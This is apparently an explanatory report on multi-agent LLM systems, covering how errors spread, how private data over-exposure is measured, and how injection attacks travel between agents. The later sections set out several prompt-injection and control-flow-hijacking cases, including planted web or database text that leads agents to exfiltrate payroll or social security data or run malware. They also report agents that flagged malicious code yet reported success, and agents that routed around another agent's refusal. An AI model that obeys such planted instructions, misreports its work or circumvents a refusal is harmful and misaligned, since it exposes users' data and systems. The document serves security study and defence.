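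A lone dissenter reduced conformity in only one of the two main experiments. In Hussain and Nielbo's test, one correct peer reduced it by 7.5 points on MMLU and 16 on SimpleQA. In Soffer and colleagues' test, a correct peer from the same group as the wrong majority made no difference. If the majority came from the model's own group and the correct peer from the other, the model conformed even more, 21.4% of the time. Adding one sceptical agent from a different supplier may therefore not make the other agents less likely to conform.

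*Easier to Mislead Than to Correct* recommends treating other agents' answers as claims to check, not as votes, because agreement on a wrong answer misled models more effectively than agreement on a right answer corrected them. A vote taken before any discussion can still be useful, as in the debate study described earlier, although answers given independently can share a false premise.

### Tracking claims and blocking bad ones

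Xie and colleagues propose a remedy that records where each claim came from. A program intercepts every message between agents and splits it into single claims, such as "six engineers are leaving". A small language model compares each claim with those the system has already confirmed. The program passes on a claim that follows from the confirmed ones. If a claim contradicts them, the program returns the message to its sender with the conflicting evidence and asks for a new version.

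Most of the difficulty comes from claims that the record neither supports nor contradicts. The designer can have the program pass these on with a warning tag, check only those from agents in central positions, or check them all against outside evidence. The table shows how these three policies and two alternatives performed in tests on three frameworks. A result is usable if it completes the task without relying on the planted claim.

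| Protection | Results free of the planted claim | Usable results | Tokens per usable result | Seconds per usable result |
| :- | :- | :- | :- | :- |
| Each agent reviews its own messages | 32% | 32% | 12,749 | 92 |
| Claim record, uncertain claims tagged | 89% | 88% | 21,227 | 150 |
| Claim record, central agents' uncertain claims checked | 93% | 91% | 30,844 | 180 |
| Claim record, all uncertain claims checked | 94% | 93% | 57,610 | 218 |
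| AGrail, which blocks whole messages | 79% | 11% | 19,902 | 99 |

The version of the claim record that used the fewest tokens provided most of the benefit. Checking every uncertain claim used 2.7 times as many tokens and produced five more usable results per hundred. AGrail kept out most of the planted claims, but the task usually failed because blocking a whole message also removes the correct claims in it.

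Detection alone helped very little. When the researchers kept the checks but removed the step that blocks or returns bad claims, 3.1% of results were free of the planted claim, compared with 2.2% with no protection. A warning that a later agent can ignore is therefore much less useful than blocking the message.

These tests are less informative about honest mistakes. In two of the three versions, the planted claim was disguised as company policy or an urgent security fix, and the checker had a knowledge base built for the experiment. A wrong salary total wouldn't have those warning signs, and no outside reference would contain the correct total. The record could also make matters worse if it ever listed a false claim as confirmed, because the program would then send back correct claims that contradicted the false one.

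Even without automatic blocking, a record of sources would help with repeated claims. If three reports mention six departures and all three trace back to one line in the orchestrator's task description, the record shows that the budget has only one source for the figure, though it doesn't show that the figure is wrong.

### Scoring messages by attention

An approach that needs less computation is to estimate from a model's internal activity whether a message is trustworthy. In *To trust or not to trust*, He, Dai and colleagues (2025) did this using attention, the weights a model gives to earlier text. Models compute several sets of these weights in parallel, in components called heads. The researchers had a small model, Llama 3.1 8B, read each message and measured how much attention each of its 32 heads gave the message, averaged over the model's layers.

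They then trained six simple classifiers on these 32 numbers, each to estimate the probability of one kind of fault: factual error, faulty logic, irrelevance, bias, lack of clarity or poor language. The program blocks a message if any probability is above its threshold. The agents can use a different model, since the small one only reads their messages.

In tests with four kinds of attack, the method detected 77% to 90% of harmful messages. Asking a model to rate the messages, or measuring how predictable their wording was, detected 43% to 68%. The method scored a message in 0.41 seconds, while asking a model took 11.71 seconds. In attack-free runs that reached the right answer, the method still flagged about 7% to 10% of messages. Across all attack-free runs, it raised the error rate by up to about 4 percentage points.

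The score for factual accuracy matters most for honest mistakes, and it is the weakest. On the researchers' own dataset, it flagged 91% of false messages but also 33% of sound ones. At those rates, if 5 out of 100 subagent reports contained a factual error, the score would flag four or five of them, along with about 31 correct reports. To deal with this, He and colleagues send uncertain cases to a second model that can search the web, which adds cost and wouldn't help with a private payroll table.

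Their system also keeps a history for each agent and removes any agent if more than 80% of its recent messages look untrustworthy. This caught every attacker in their tests, but it wouldn't catch a payroll subagent that is right nineteen times out of twenty. An orchestrator is likely to believe that subagent's occasional mistakes because it is usually right.

### Where to put the checks

Checking every message takes a lot of compute, so it would help to know in advance which agents are most likely to pass on an error. Yu and colleagues developed REPA (Response-Aware Error Propagation among Agents) for this. They run each question twice, once normally and once with a planted error. A separate model scores how much each agent's input and output changed, for four kinds of error.

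REPA uses these pairs to estimate two matrices for each agent. A describes how changes from the planted error and from other agents' messages combine in the agent's input, and M describes how a change in its input affects its output. The predicted change in output is

x = MAf,

where f lists the changes arriving from outside and from other agents. The method carries each prediction forward to the next agent. With only one kind of error, the matrices reduce to ordinary numbers. If the payroll subagent passes on half of a change and the writer passes on 80% of what it receives, the predicted effect on the budget is 0.5 × 0.8, or 40% of the original change. If the error also reaches the budget by another route worth 20%, the total is 60%.

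Across the three Qwen models, REPA's ranking of how strongly systems would respond to errors had an average correlation of 0.84 with the measured ranking, compared with 0.47 for a direct regression from the planted error to the final output. REPA's advantage over the regression was much smaller in predicting the size of the effect, with an average error of 0.23 on a scale from 0 to 1, compared with 0.25. On ten different sets of questions, REPA's rank correlation ranged from 0.50 to 0.93.

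The researchers then tested whether the measurements could guide repairs. They disabled one or two agents in each system, which reduced accuracy from 32% to 17%. Each repair method could then choose one agent to restore. Restoring the agent REPA chose brought accuracy back to 31%, higher than restoring a random agent, the last agent, or the agent whose output had changed most.

Choosing the agent with the largest change often identifies the wrong one, since an agent's output can change simply because its input did. If the payroll subagent returns nothing, the writer subagent's budget may look worse than the payroll report. REPA subtracts the part of each agent's decline that earlier agents explain, so it would select the payroll subagent. In a separate test, REPA located the fault 77% of the time, compared with 43% for choosing the largest change.

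The same idea can reduce token use when agents need retrieved documents. Giving the documents to one agent chosen by REPA used 55% to 60% as many tokens as giving them to every agent. Accuracy was 2 points lower with the 9-billion-parameter model and fell further with the 14-billion one, but it was 4 points higher with the 122-billion one.

However, the disabled agents returned an obvious placeholder, which is much easier to find than a plausible but wrong salary total. Choosing a repair also required comparing the failed run with a run of the same question in which no agents were disabled. A company preparing a new budget doesn't have such a run, and if it did, it could use that run's answer without repairing anything.

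REPA therefore looks more useful for testing a system before release. A designer could replay last quarter's budget, whose correct total the finance team already knows, with a wrong leaving date planted in the payroll subagent's report. The designer could then run it again with the same wrong date in the orchestrator's task description instead. If only the second error reached the finished budget, checking the task description against the personnel department's records would be a better use of money than adding a reviewer for every subagent.

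## How much private data should a subagent see?

A reviewer could check the payroll subagent's total more thoroughly if it had every engineer's name and salary. But the budget needs only one total per department, and sending the full list would copy it into the reviewer's context and probably into another log. Under data minimisation, the names and salaries would stay in the payroll database.

*Privacy Preference Controls for Agentic Systems* (2026) explains why deciding what data to share is harder for agents than for ordinary software. A conventional payroll program sends whichever fields its designer chose. An agent gets a request in everyday language, such as "prepare the staffing budget", and has to work out which data the task needs, which may not be clear to anyone at the start. An agent can therefore share too much even when neither it nor an attacker is trying to steal data.

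### Does trust make agents share more?

Xu and colleagues tested whether agents reveal more to agents they trust. In each exchange, one agent held secrets and another asked it for help. The 19 scenarios took place in companies, on a deep-sea expedition and in a Mars colony. They set the first agent's trust in the second at 0.1, 0.5 or 0.9, and ran 1,488 exchanges using four models and three agent-building frameworks.

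They illustrate their predictions with the payroll request described earlier. At low trust, the agent with the records should return only the total, such as $50,000 a month. At medium trust, it might add the average salary for each type of engineer. At high trust, it might add a list of names and salaries.

Their first measure, the over-exposure rate, is the share of exchanges that reveal more than the task needs. The second, authorization drift, is the variance of that rate across the three trust levels. For OpenAI's GPT, the over-exposure rates were 0.05, 0.34 and 0.41, with a mean of 0.267, so the drift was

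[(0.05 − 0.267)² + (0.34 − 0.267)² + (0.41 − 0.267)²] / 3 ≈ 0.024.

This was the lowest drift of the four models. The small model Llama-3-8B had the highest, at 0.078, and its over-exposure rate rose from 5% at low trust to 71% at high trust.

Drift measures how much the rate of oversharing changes with trust. In the framework AutoGen, the model DeepSeek revealed too much in 38% of exchanges at low trust and 56% at high trust, for a drift of only 0.007. In another framework, AgentScope, its rate was lower at every trust level, but its drift was about four times as high. A designer who compared only drift would therefore choose AutoGen, even though DeepSeek overshared more often there.

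Xu and colleagues also report that task success rose with trust, which would mean a trade-off between better teamwork and less over-sharing. But the paper doesn't separately show that trust helped the agents finish their tasks. The only success rates it gives are 0.05, 0.22 and 0.71, for Llama-3-8B. These are identical to that model's over-exposure rates, and the paper cites the same chart for both.

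Part of the effect of trust on over-exposure was also built into the experiment, because the trust setting controlled how strictly an agent refused or verified requests and how much detail it gave, including whether it added individual records. The results are a useful warning to a designer who plans to write "trust the budget agent completely" in a subagent's instructions, but they don't show that agents become careless on their own as they work together.

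The scenarios mostly concern passwords and access, not payroll, and in some, revealing the secret may be the right decision. In one, a warehouse full of gold is on fire, and the manager can't move the gold without help from an employee who doesn't know the password. GPT never revealed the password at low trust and always did at medium and high trust. The strictest version of the measure counts any sensitive disclosure as over-exposure, including one needed to save the gold.

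Individual scenarios don't always follow the trend. In one, the researchers told an employee to pretend that the boss had ordered a new password. With DeepSeek in AutoGen, over-exposure fell from 80% at low trust to 40% at medium and high trust. Across the experiment, this kind of impersonation led to over-exposure in 20% of exchanges, compared with 41% for emergencies and requests outside an agent's normal duties. Xu and colleagues think agents recognise obvious signs of an attack more easily. An urgent, honest request from the finance team might therefore be more likely to make an agent reveal the full salary list than a clumsy attempt at fraud.

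### Splitting secrets and adding a guardian

Xu and colleagues tested two defences. The first divides a secret among several agents, so that a minimum number, say three out of five, must cooperate to reconstruct it. A simpler version for payroll would give one agent the names matched to employee numbers and another the salaries. The second agent could calculate the total, but neither would have a list of named salaries.

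The second defence is a guardian agent, which checks each outgoing message against the privacy policy and the minimum information the task needs. It then allows, shortens or refuses the message, or asks for verification. If the payroll subagent drafted a list of salaries, the guardian could reduce it to a total. The researchers combined the guardian with confidentiality coaching and practice drills, so their results don't isolate the guardian's effect.

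| Model and defence | Over-exposure at low trust | Medium | High | Drift |
| :- | :- | :- | :- | :- |
| DeepSeek, no defence | 12% | 42% | 50% | 0.0268 |
| DeepSeek, split secrets | 21% | 30% | 39% | 0.0055 |
| DeepSeek, guardian | 10% | 33% | 40% | 0.0165 |
| Llama-3-8B, no defence | 5% | 22% | 71% | 0.0783 |
| Llama-3-8B, split secrets | 15% | 25% | 38% | 0.0091 |
| Llama-3-8B, guardian | 9% | 24% | 36% | 0.0128 |

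Splitting secrets reduced drift the most, but partly because it raised the over-exposure rate at low trust. The agents had to exchange extra messages to coordinate, and the researchers counted these as slight exposure even when they contained no personal data. The guardian had the lower over-exposure rate with both models when averaged over the three trust levels. Xu and colleagues recommend using the two defences together, although they tested them only separately. With either defence, agents still revealed too much in more than a third of high-trust exchanges.

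### Leaks that the final answer doesn't show

*AgentLeak* (El Yagoubi, Badu-Marfo and Al Mallah, 2026) examines a healthcare system in which a scheduling agent produced an appointment confirmation with no unnecessary private data. But the agent had included the patient's entire medical record in a message to another agent.

To measure how often this happens, they wrote 1,000 scenarios, split equally among healthcare, finance, law and corporate work. A typical scenario had 29 private fields, such as diagnoses or account numbers, and a task that needed only three of them. Two specialists in the relevant domain judged which fields the task needed. Five models attempted each scenario both as a single agent and as a coordinator with one worker, which gave 4,979 usable pairs of runs.

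| Where unneeded private data appeared | Single agent | Coordinator and worker |
| :- | :- | :- |
| Final output | 43.2% | 27.2% |
| Messages between agents | Not applicable | 68.8% |
| Shared memory | Not applicable | 46.7% |
| Any of these | 43.2% | 68.9% |

In 41.7% of the two-agent runs, private data leaked into the messages or memory but not the final output, so an audit of final outputs alone would have missed the leak. The two-agent systems leaked less in their final outputs than single agents did, but El Yagoubi and colleagues suggest this may be partly because the coordinator had a more structured prompt.

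All five models leaked private data more often in messages than in final outputs. Claude 3.5 Sonnet leaked least, in 3.3% of final outputs and in the messages of 28.1% of runs. Mistral Large leaked most, in 47.5% of final outputs and in the messages of 96.2% of runs. All five models are now well out of date.

Half of the scenarios included an attack, and the paper attributes much of the leakage in messages to these attacks. But in the main experiment's attack-free runs, messages leaked private data 69.3% of the time, slightly more than in the experiment as a whole. The agents seem to have shared most of this data to give each other enough background.

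The strict definition of a leak also helps explain the high rate. A run counts as a leak if any message includes a private field that the task does not need, even in paraphrase. A typical scenario has 26 such fields, and one unnecessary phone number counts the same as a complete medical record. A table of definitions in the paper is stricter and treats *every* private field as unauthorised in internal messages. If the tests used that definition, they also counted some data that the worker needed as leaks.

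### Does sharing inside one system do any harm?

If the payroll subagent sends the orchestrator a full salary list and the orchestrator emails only the totals, nobody outside the system learns anyone's salary. The two agents may run on the same company's computers and work for a finance manager who is entitled to see the list. It seems excessive to treat this like sending the list to a stranger.

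El Yagoubi and colleagues partly accept this objection. They distinguish between breaking the minimisation rule, increasing risk, and disclosing data to someone unauthorised. Their experiment measures the first, and they don't claim that every unnecessary message harms someone.

They still think unnecessary sharing matters because internal data can end up in places nobody intended. In a smaller test with 100 scenarios per model, agents sent unneeded sensitive data to external tools in 62% to 86% of scenarios, and the data appeared in system logs even more often. Engineers may read those logs to fix an unrelated fault, or a supplier may store them longer than the company expects. An attacker who later takes over a subagent can get a salary list from it only if the subagent has one.

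The European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) also requires organisations to use only the personal data necessary for a given purpose. The American health privacy law HIPAA has a "minimum necessary" standard, and Quebec's Law 25 imposes a similar limit. A company could therefore break the law by giving a subagent more personal data than its task requires, even if no outsider sees the data. However, El Yagoubi and colleagues note that regulators have yet to settle how these laws apply to messages between agents.

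These are good reasons to avoid unnecessary sharing, but the 68.8% is closer to a measure of how often agents created an avoidable risk. It is not the rate at which sharing caused harm.

### What the protections cost

El Yagoubi and colleagues compared several common protections on a separate set of scenarios without attacks.

| Protection | Leaks in final output | Leaks in messages or memory |
| :- | :- | :- |
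| None | 48% | 31% |
| Instruction to protect privacy | 19% | 29% |
| Separate roles for agents | 22% | 28% |
| Filter on the final output | 1% | 31% |

The filter almost eliminated leaks in final outputs, but had no effect on leaks in messages and memory because it never inspected them. The researchers then built a filter for internal messages and memory and tested it on 120 scenarios. It reduced internal leaks from 31.5% to 2.4%, but task completion fell from 78.6% to 73.9%. Most of the extra failures were in tasks where one agent legitimately needed another's data.

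A complete ban on sharing sensitive data reduced task completion much more. Under the ban, agents completed only 35% to 65% of tasks in 50 scenarios designed to test this trade-off. For example, a payroll subagent that couldn't share any information derived from salaries would be unable to help with the budget.

Blocking a message can also harm the user. *Protecting the System, Stranding the User* (2026) gives the example of an agent arranging an apartment rental for someone. The letting agency's agent demands a full bank history, and the security system stops the task, which keeps the data safe but makes the user lose the holding deposit. Similarly, a guardian that simply rejects a report with names in it could make the finance team miss its deadline. The guardian should instead send back the total without the names, or tell the orchestrator what is wrong so that it can ask again.

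### Do newer models share less?

*PiSAs* (Gupta, Mohammadi Sepahvand and colleagues, 2026) provides the best evidence on current models. It tested eight models, including GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1, on 265 workplace tasks such as assigning jobs and planning hospital discharges. All the agents were cooperative and were told to prioritise privacy, and every task could be solved correctly without using inappropriate facts. The table gives averages for the eight models, counting an inappropriate fact as passed on if an agent shared it in any of three runs.

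| Arrangement | Inappropriate facts passed on | Needed facts gathered | Tasks done correctly |
| :- | :- | :- | :- |
| One agent with all the data | 36.8% | 96.0% | 71.9% |
| One agent per user, under a coordinator | 26.4% | 70.0% | 48.9% |
| One agent per user, as peers | 19.0% | 56.9% | 53.4% |

Dividing the data among agents reduced inappropriate sharing, but mostly because the agents shared less of everything. The trade-off between privacy and task accuracy varied a lot between models. Under a coordinator, GPT-6 Astra passed on 15.6% of inappropriate facts and got 33.7% of tasks right, while Claude Fable 5.1 passed on 18.1% and got 71.2% right.

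The kind of fact mattered even more. When GPT-5.6 Sol worked as a single agent, it passed on only 0.2% of personal facts unrelated to the task, but 35.7% of private details attached to a fact the task needed and 42.9% of facts that looked relevant to the decision but weren't. In the staffing example, a payroll record might say that an engineer is on half pay during cancer treatment. The subagent would probably leave out the engineer's home address, which is clearly irrelevant to a budget. It would be much more likely to pass on the diagnosis, because the record mentions it in the same sentence as the half pay.

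Gupta and colleagues also gave agents a shared memory alongside their private ones. Agents then gathered more of the facts they needed and sent fewer inappropriate facts in messages. But the share of restricted facts that reached the wrong user rose from 15–28% to 36–50%, depending on the privacy instructions. Much of the leakage now occurred through the shared memory instead of messages.

*AgentCIScope* (Guo, Chen and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar weakness in single agents that send information to outside recipients. Across 12 combinations of model and agent software, agents completed at least 93.8% of their tasks but leaked protected data in 32.5% to 94.4% of them. GPT-6 Astra leaked in 37% or 45% of tasks, depending on the software. On average, the agents revealed 17.1% of protected credit-card details but 84.7% of personal preferences. These rates overstate the danger in ordinary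 work, because the researchers wrote instructions to tempt agents to share and kept only tasks that had already made another agent leak. Still, the gap between credit-card details and preferences suggests that current models recognise obviously sensitive data, such as a salary, much better than data that is private only in a particular setting, such as an engineer's reason for leaving.

Collaborator-style subagents may be more likely to leak private data than tool-style ones because they talk more. Across 4,410 pairings of two agents and a task, Sharma, Hussain and colleagues (2026) found in *Loose Lips* that leakage rose as much as threefold when conversations went from one turn to six. Models that shared more of the information a task needed also leaked more unneeded information, though all seven models tested were small or older open-weight ones. *Got a Secret?* (2026) found that agents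 become more likely to disclose sensitive information after seeing their peers do so. For example, if the research subagent mentions an employee by name, the payroll subagent may treat names as acceptable from then on.

### Checking where a fact will go next

A guardian that checks only the next recipient can miss a later leak. For example, the orchestrator may need the names of two engineers who haven't confirmed that they are leaving, so that it can ask the personnel department about them. The email subagent doesn't need the names, but it could get them if the orchestrator copies its notes into the final message.

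*Judging Before Propagation* (Wu, Delattre and Cao, 2026) gives a privacy judge the planned workflow, so it can check every agent that a fact would reach. A strict version withholds the fact if any later recipient shouldn't have it. A more flexible version releases the fact but removes it before it reaches that recipient. Both versions also account for what each agent already has, since two harmless facts can reveal a secret together.

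The test used 144 cases with four agents each, and an attacker controlled at least one agent in every case. The agents ran on Claude Haiku 4.5, and the judge was GPT-5.6 Luna.

| Protection | Unauthorised disclosures per case | Questions answered correctly |
| :- | :- | :- |
| None | 15.84 | 81% |
| Checking each transfer as it happens | 6.11 | 81% |
| Planned workflow, flexible version | 1.49 | 80% |
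| Planned workflow, strict version | 0.62 | 78% |

The strict version prevented 96% of unauthorised disclosures and lowered accuracy by only three percentage points, but it needs a capable judge. When Claude Haiku 4.5 also did the judging, accuracy under the strict version fell from 81% to 62%. The judge also used about 145,000 tokens per run. The method assumes that the workflow doesn't change once the task has started, and an orchestrator that often starts new subagents partway through a job would break that assumption.

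### Ways to pass less

Judges and guardians have less to do if the private data never enters the conversation. In the budget example, the simplest way to keep it out is to give the payroll subagent a database tool that returns totals and counts but no individual records. The tool could return the salary total for engineering and the number of departures that are confirmed (four) and unconfirmed (two). These figures would be enough to avoid the $60,000 mistake described earlier without showing any agent an employee's name.

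Gupta and colleagues found that GPT-5.6 Sol passed on far fewer inappropriate facts when it received the facts it needed with their private details removed, along with labels marking what was private. They call this condition idealised because someone has to know in advance what the task requires. That is a serious obstacle for an open-ended investigation, but a finance team that prepares the same budget every quarter already knows which facts the task requires.

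Totals can still reveal individual salaries. If the engineering payroll is $750,000 in January and $735,000 in February, and one person left in between, that person earned $15,000 a month. The payroll total for a department with one employee is that person's salary. The tool could refuse to return totals for very small groups, and the orchestrator could ask for one quarterly figure instead of three monthly ones.

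Even when an agent needs individual records, it can often work with less detail. *Minim* (Yu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) scores each item on a user's screen for how sensitive it is and how much the task needs it. The program then keeps, generalizes or removes each item before anything leaves the user's device. Applied to the engineer on half pay, this would keep the pay rate, change "cancer treatment" to "on leave" if the budget needs a reason, and remove the name. *ToolMinimize* (2026) applies a similar test to tool calls. It intercepts each call before it runs and checks the inputs against the minimum the tool needs, which preferably comes from the tool's own description. This could catch an employee's name in one of the research subagent's web searches.

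An agent can also pass a reference instead of the contents. The payroll subagent could save its calculations in a restricted file and give the orchestrator only the location. If the reviewer needs to check the total without seeing the salaries, a script could repeat the calculation inside the database and report whether the two figures match.

But a reference doesn't protect private data if the recipient can open it. *MasDrift* (2026) describes three agents that audited a company's support queue for exposed personal data and then notified an outside party. Two put their findings in the message, including which customers had which kinds of sensitive data on file. The third sent only the identifier of a draft report, but this had the same effect because the draft contained the same findings. A check that looked only for names and card numbers in the message would have let the identifier through.

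The last step is to delete data after use. When the budget is finished, the program can end the payroll subagent's conversation and delete its working file, but other copies may remain in the orchestrator's context, in forks made from it, in shared memory and in logs. El Yagoubi and colleagues recommend that companies record all internal messages to find leaks, and that they limit how long they keep those records. Without such limits, the log that shows the payroll subagent sent too many salaries would become a permanent copy of them. The program could avoid this by recording that a message contained 50 named salaries without storing the names or amounts.

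## How does an attack on one agent reach the others?

Honest mistakes spread because other agents believe them, but an attack can also spread because other agents carry out its instructions. In the staffing example, a line planted in a web page tells any AI system reading it to email out the payroll file. The research subagent can't do this itself, but it may report that it can't finish the job until someone sends the file to an outside address. The orchestrator then has a request in its own subagent's words, with no sign that it came from a stranger's web page. It is also able to fulfill the request, because it can call one subagent that reads the payroll data and another that sends email.

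### The confused deputy

Security researchers call this the confused deputy problem, a term Hardy introduced in 1988. A confused deputy is a program that someone else tricks into using its legitimate authority for them. In the example, the email subagent has permission to send email and nobody has broken into it, so a check of that permission alone would let the message through. *SoK* (Yang, Xu and colleagues, 2026), a review of 197 works on the security of multi-agent systems, describes the recurring failure as a loss of origin, purpose or scope as a task passes from agent to agent.

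*Multi-Agent Systems Execute Arbitrary Malicious Code* (Triedman, Jha and Shmatikov, 2025) distinguishes between the data that agents produce and their status reports. A wage forecast is data, while "The page would not load" and "I need another file to continue" are status reports, which the orchestrator uses to decide what to do next. An orchestrator that treats web content as untrusted may still act on a false status report that originated in a web page, because the report appears to come from the subagent. The orchestrator can't simply ignore status reports, since it needs them to recover from ordinary failures.

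### Hijacking the orchestrator's plan

Triedman and colleagues tested this weakness in three agent-building frameworks (AutoGen, Crew AI and MetaGPT) using GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 models. A user asked the system to look at a web page where the attacker had disguised a request as an error report. If the attack worked, the system tried to run a program that would have given the attacker control of the computer. The researchers call this control-flow hijacking because the attack changes which agent acts next and what that agent does.

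The table shows how often each system tried to run the program. The averages the paper prints for AutoGen are lower than those calculated from its results for each model, so the table gives both. AutoGen appears three times because the researchers tested three ways of choosing the next agent.

| System | Hijacking, average as printed | Hijacking, average of the models' results | Ordinary prompt injection |
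| :- | :- | :- | :- |
| AutoGen, orchestrator with a task ledger | 58% | 67% | 0% |
| AutoGen, orchestrator without a ledger | 64% | 70% | Not tested |
| AutoGen, agents in a fixed order | 58% | 77% | 1% |
| Crew AI | 53% | 53% | 0% |
| MetaGPT | 45% | 49% | 0% |

The ordinary injections, three templates from earlier research, gave the agents a command without the disguise. They almost never worked, so resistance to familiar attacks was a poor guide to the systems' safety. However, the researchers didn't test the disguised request on an agent working alone, so it's hard to know how much of the danger came from having several agents. Yang and colleagues recommend checking this by removing the interaction between agents and seeing whether the attack still works.

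The records show one way a team can be less safe than its members. In several Crew AI runs, the coding agent recognised the program as malicious and wrote warnings beside it, but reported success to the orchestrator, which then told it to run the program. In an AutoGen run, one agent refused to write malicious code, so another wrote some, with a comment warning against running it, and a third agent ran it. An orchestrator that looks for ways around obstacles can treat a refusal as one of them.

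Triedman and colleagues tested no defences, and all their models are now well out of date.

### Do agents obey each other?

In *The Dark Side of LLMs*, Lupinacci, Pironti and colleagues (2025) tested whether a model's response to a harmful command depends on who sends it. They gave 18 models a command to install malware, which came directly from a user, from a document the agent retrieved, or from another agent that had read such a document. They tried six wordings, each up to three times, and counted a model as vulnerable if any attempt worked. The last column of the table is calculated from their detailed results.

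| Source of the command | Vulnerable models | Combinations of model and wording that worked |
| :- | :- | :- |
| User | 17 of 18 | About 74% |
| Retrieved document | 15 of 18 | About 58% |
| Another agent | 18 of 18 | About 81% |

The best-known result is that every model obeyed another agent, including the three that had refused every command from a document. But overall, commands from agents worked on only one more model than commands from users, and in about 7 percentage points more combinations. The difference was large only for some of the more cautious models. Claude 4 Opus, for example, ran the command for two of the six wordings when it came from a user, one when it came from a document and five when it came from another agent.

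Lupinacci and colleagues conclude that models trust other agents more than they trust people, but their experiment varied more than who sent the command. When the command came from a user or a document, suspicious text surrounded it, such as demands to act without asking for confirmation. The first agent usually passed on the command alone, so the second agent had fewer warning signs. The second agent's instructions also told it that other agents would ask it to carry out operations, and gave it no rules about what to refuse beyond a request to work "efficiently and securely". The results therefore show that an agent whose job is to run commands for other agents will usually run a harmful one, but not that a payroll subagent with narrow instructions would do the same.

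The agent's tools also affected whether attacks worked. The researchers gave three of the models a tool meant only for testing network connections. Commands from users and documents still got through, but the attack through another agent failed with all three models because the receiving agent passed only the network address to the tool. When the researchers replaced this tool with a file-search program that could also start other programs, the attack through another agent worked on all three again.

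### Leaking data despite access controls

In *The Dark Side of LLMs*, the attacker needed an agent that could run commands. Naik, Culligan and colleagues (2026) showed in *OMNI-LEAK* that a database subagent and an email subagent can be enough to leak private data. Their orchestrator managed both subagents for a company with a public table of employee information and a private table of social security numbers, which only privileged users could access through the system.

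The attacker had no permission to see the private numbers, but could add text to the public table. When a privileged user asked a harmless question, such as which department someone worked in, the database subagent might read the planted text, fetch the private numbers and tell the orchestrator to have them emailed to the attacker. The access control worked as intended, since the user was entitled to see the numbers.

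Naik and colleagues ran 3,000 attacks on each of five models, with databases of three sizes. The table shows the average number of questions per leak when the attacker didn't know how the company had organised its database.

| Model used for every agent | Questions per leak |
| :- | :- |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 7 to 9 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 14 to 20 |
| GPT-4.1 | 34 to 56 |
| o4-mini | No leaks |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | No leaks |

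Even a low success rate can be dangerous if the planted text stays in the database. If each question has a probability p of causing a leak, the chance of at least one leak after n questions is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ.

If the planted text has a 1 in 500 chance of causing a leak each time a subagent reads it, a company whose 100 employees each ask one question a day has a 63% chance of a leak within five days. This assumes that every employee has access to the private data and that every question makes the subagent read the planted text, so the risk would usually grow more slowly.

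Claude Sonnet 4's resistance depended on which model read the database. When Claude was the orchestrator and GPT-4.1-mini ran the subagents, the attacker needed 6 to 16 questions to cause a leak. GPT-4.1-mini had paraphrased the attacker's request in a way that hid its purpose, so Claude never received the original wording. With the roles swapped, most tests produced no leak, and the rest took at least 84 questions. A company that uses a weaker model for its subagents to save money may therefore lose much of the protection its stronger orchestrator seems to offer.

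The researchers also ran the comparison that Yang and colleagues recommend, testing the database agent alone and then under an orchestrator. The attack copied private data into the public table. GPT-4.1 leaked once in 167 to 250 questions alone and once in 42 to 63 under the orchestrator. Claude Sonnet 4 never leaked alone, but leaked once in 78 to 500 questions under the orchestrator. Gemini 2.5 Flash became slightly safer. So a team can be less secure than a single agent, depending on the model.

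Naik and colleagues recommend checking data before it enters the database, monitoring every message between agents and alerting a person to suspicious activity. They didn't test any of these defences.

### Defences in a six-agent system

Paul and Nandy (2026) tested defences in *Beyond Single-Model Injection*. Their system for analysing financial documents had an orchestrator and five subagents, which retrieved documents, ran code, analysed data, checked compliance and wrote the output. Paul and Nandy tried 50 versions each of 14 kinds of attack, and counted an attack as successful if an agent did something outside its role.

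The researchers then tested four defences. Signed messages carry a code identifying the sender and a record of which agents contributed. Message cleaning checks the format and length of every message between agents and looks for hidden instructions. Role limits prevent each agent from using tools its job doesn't require. A monitor looks for unusual message patterns, such as one agent contacting another that it normally has no reason to contact.

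| Where the attack entered | Instructions only | Best single defence | All four defences |
| :- | :- | :- | :- |
| User's request | 19% | 8.4% (message cleaning) | 3.8% |
| Results from tools | 43% | 9.5% (message cleaning) | 4.6% |
| Messages between agents | 31% | 2.8% (signed messages) | 1.2% |
| Orchestrator's coordination | 28% | 4.5% (monitor) | 3.4% |

Paul and Nandy report that 4.2% of attacks succeeded overall with all four defences, although the rates in the table average about 3.2% when weighted by the number of attacks. The defences added about 5% to the system's running time.

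The 31% rate for messages between agents is closer to a worst case than an average, because the researchers tested GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3 70B and reported only the highest rate for each attack. All three models are old. But the attacks were fixed once the tests began, and Paul and Nandy warn that an attacker who adapts to the defences could succeed more often.

The result for signed messages is surprising. A signature can stop an outsider from impersonating the research subagent, but if a malicious page has influenced that subagent, its report still comes from the subagent and should have a valid signature. The record of contributors may have helped, but Paul and Nandy didn't test it separately.

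In *Trust propagation and structural containment in Multi-agent LLM pipelines*, Safin, Zisad and colleagues (2026) replaced a reviewing agent with a program that sent forged approvals to the agent that carried out actions. When the attacker also had the signing key and signatures were the only defense, every forged approval led to an action. A separate check of whether the policy permitted each action blocked all the unsafe ones.

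Safin and colleagues also found that an attack can do damage without taking control of an agent. When they planted a fake approval in a document, the reviewer never approved an unsafe task, but it became so cautious that it blocked 49% of legitimate ones. Adding an agent to remove fake approvals before the review reduced this to 7%. In the staffing example, a planted line could make the finance team miss its deadline even if no agent obeyed it.

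### Agents recruiting each other at ServiceNow

Similar weaknesses exist in commercial products. The security company AppOmni found one in Now Assist, the AI assistant in ServiceNow's software for managing workplace requests (The Hacker News, 2025). An agent that can't finish a job alone can find others to help. By default, the software groups agents in the same chat channel into a team and lets them discover each other, often without the customer realising.

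Aaron Costello, a researcher at AppOmni, used a ServiceNow account that could create support tickets but couldn't read other people's. He put a request in a new ticket. When an administrator asked an agent to categorise the ticket, that agent called on a second agent, which copied the contents of a restricted ticket into the one Costello could read. In other tests, agents gave a user administrator rights and emailed records out of the system. ServiceNow's own protection against prompt injection was on throughout.

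Unless a customer changes the settings, agents run with the privileges of the person who started the conversation. The agents in the ticket test therefore had the administrator's privileges. TechRadar's *Second-order prompt injection can turn AI into a malicious insider* describes the attack as low-privileged agents recruiting higher-privileged ones, but the second agent added only a tool for changing records. That agent was a confused deputy because it used the administrator's privileges to act for the person who wrote the ticket.

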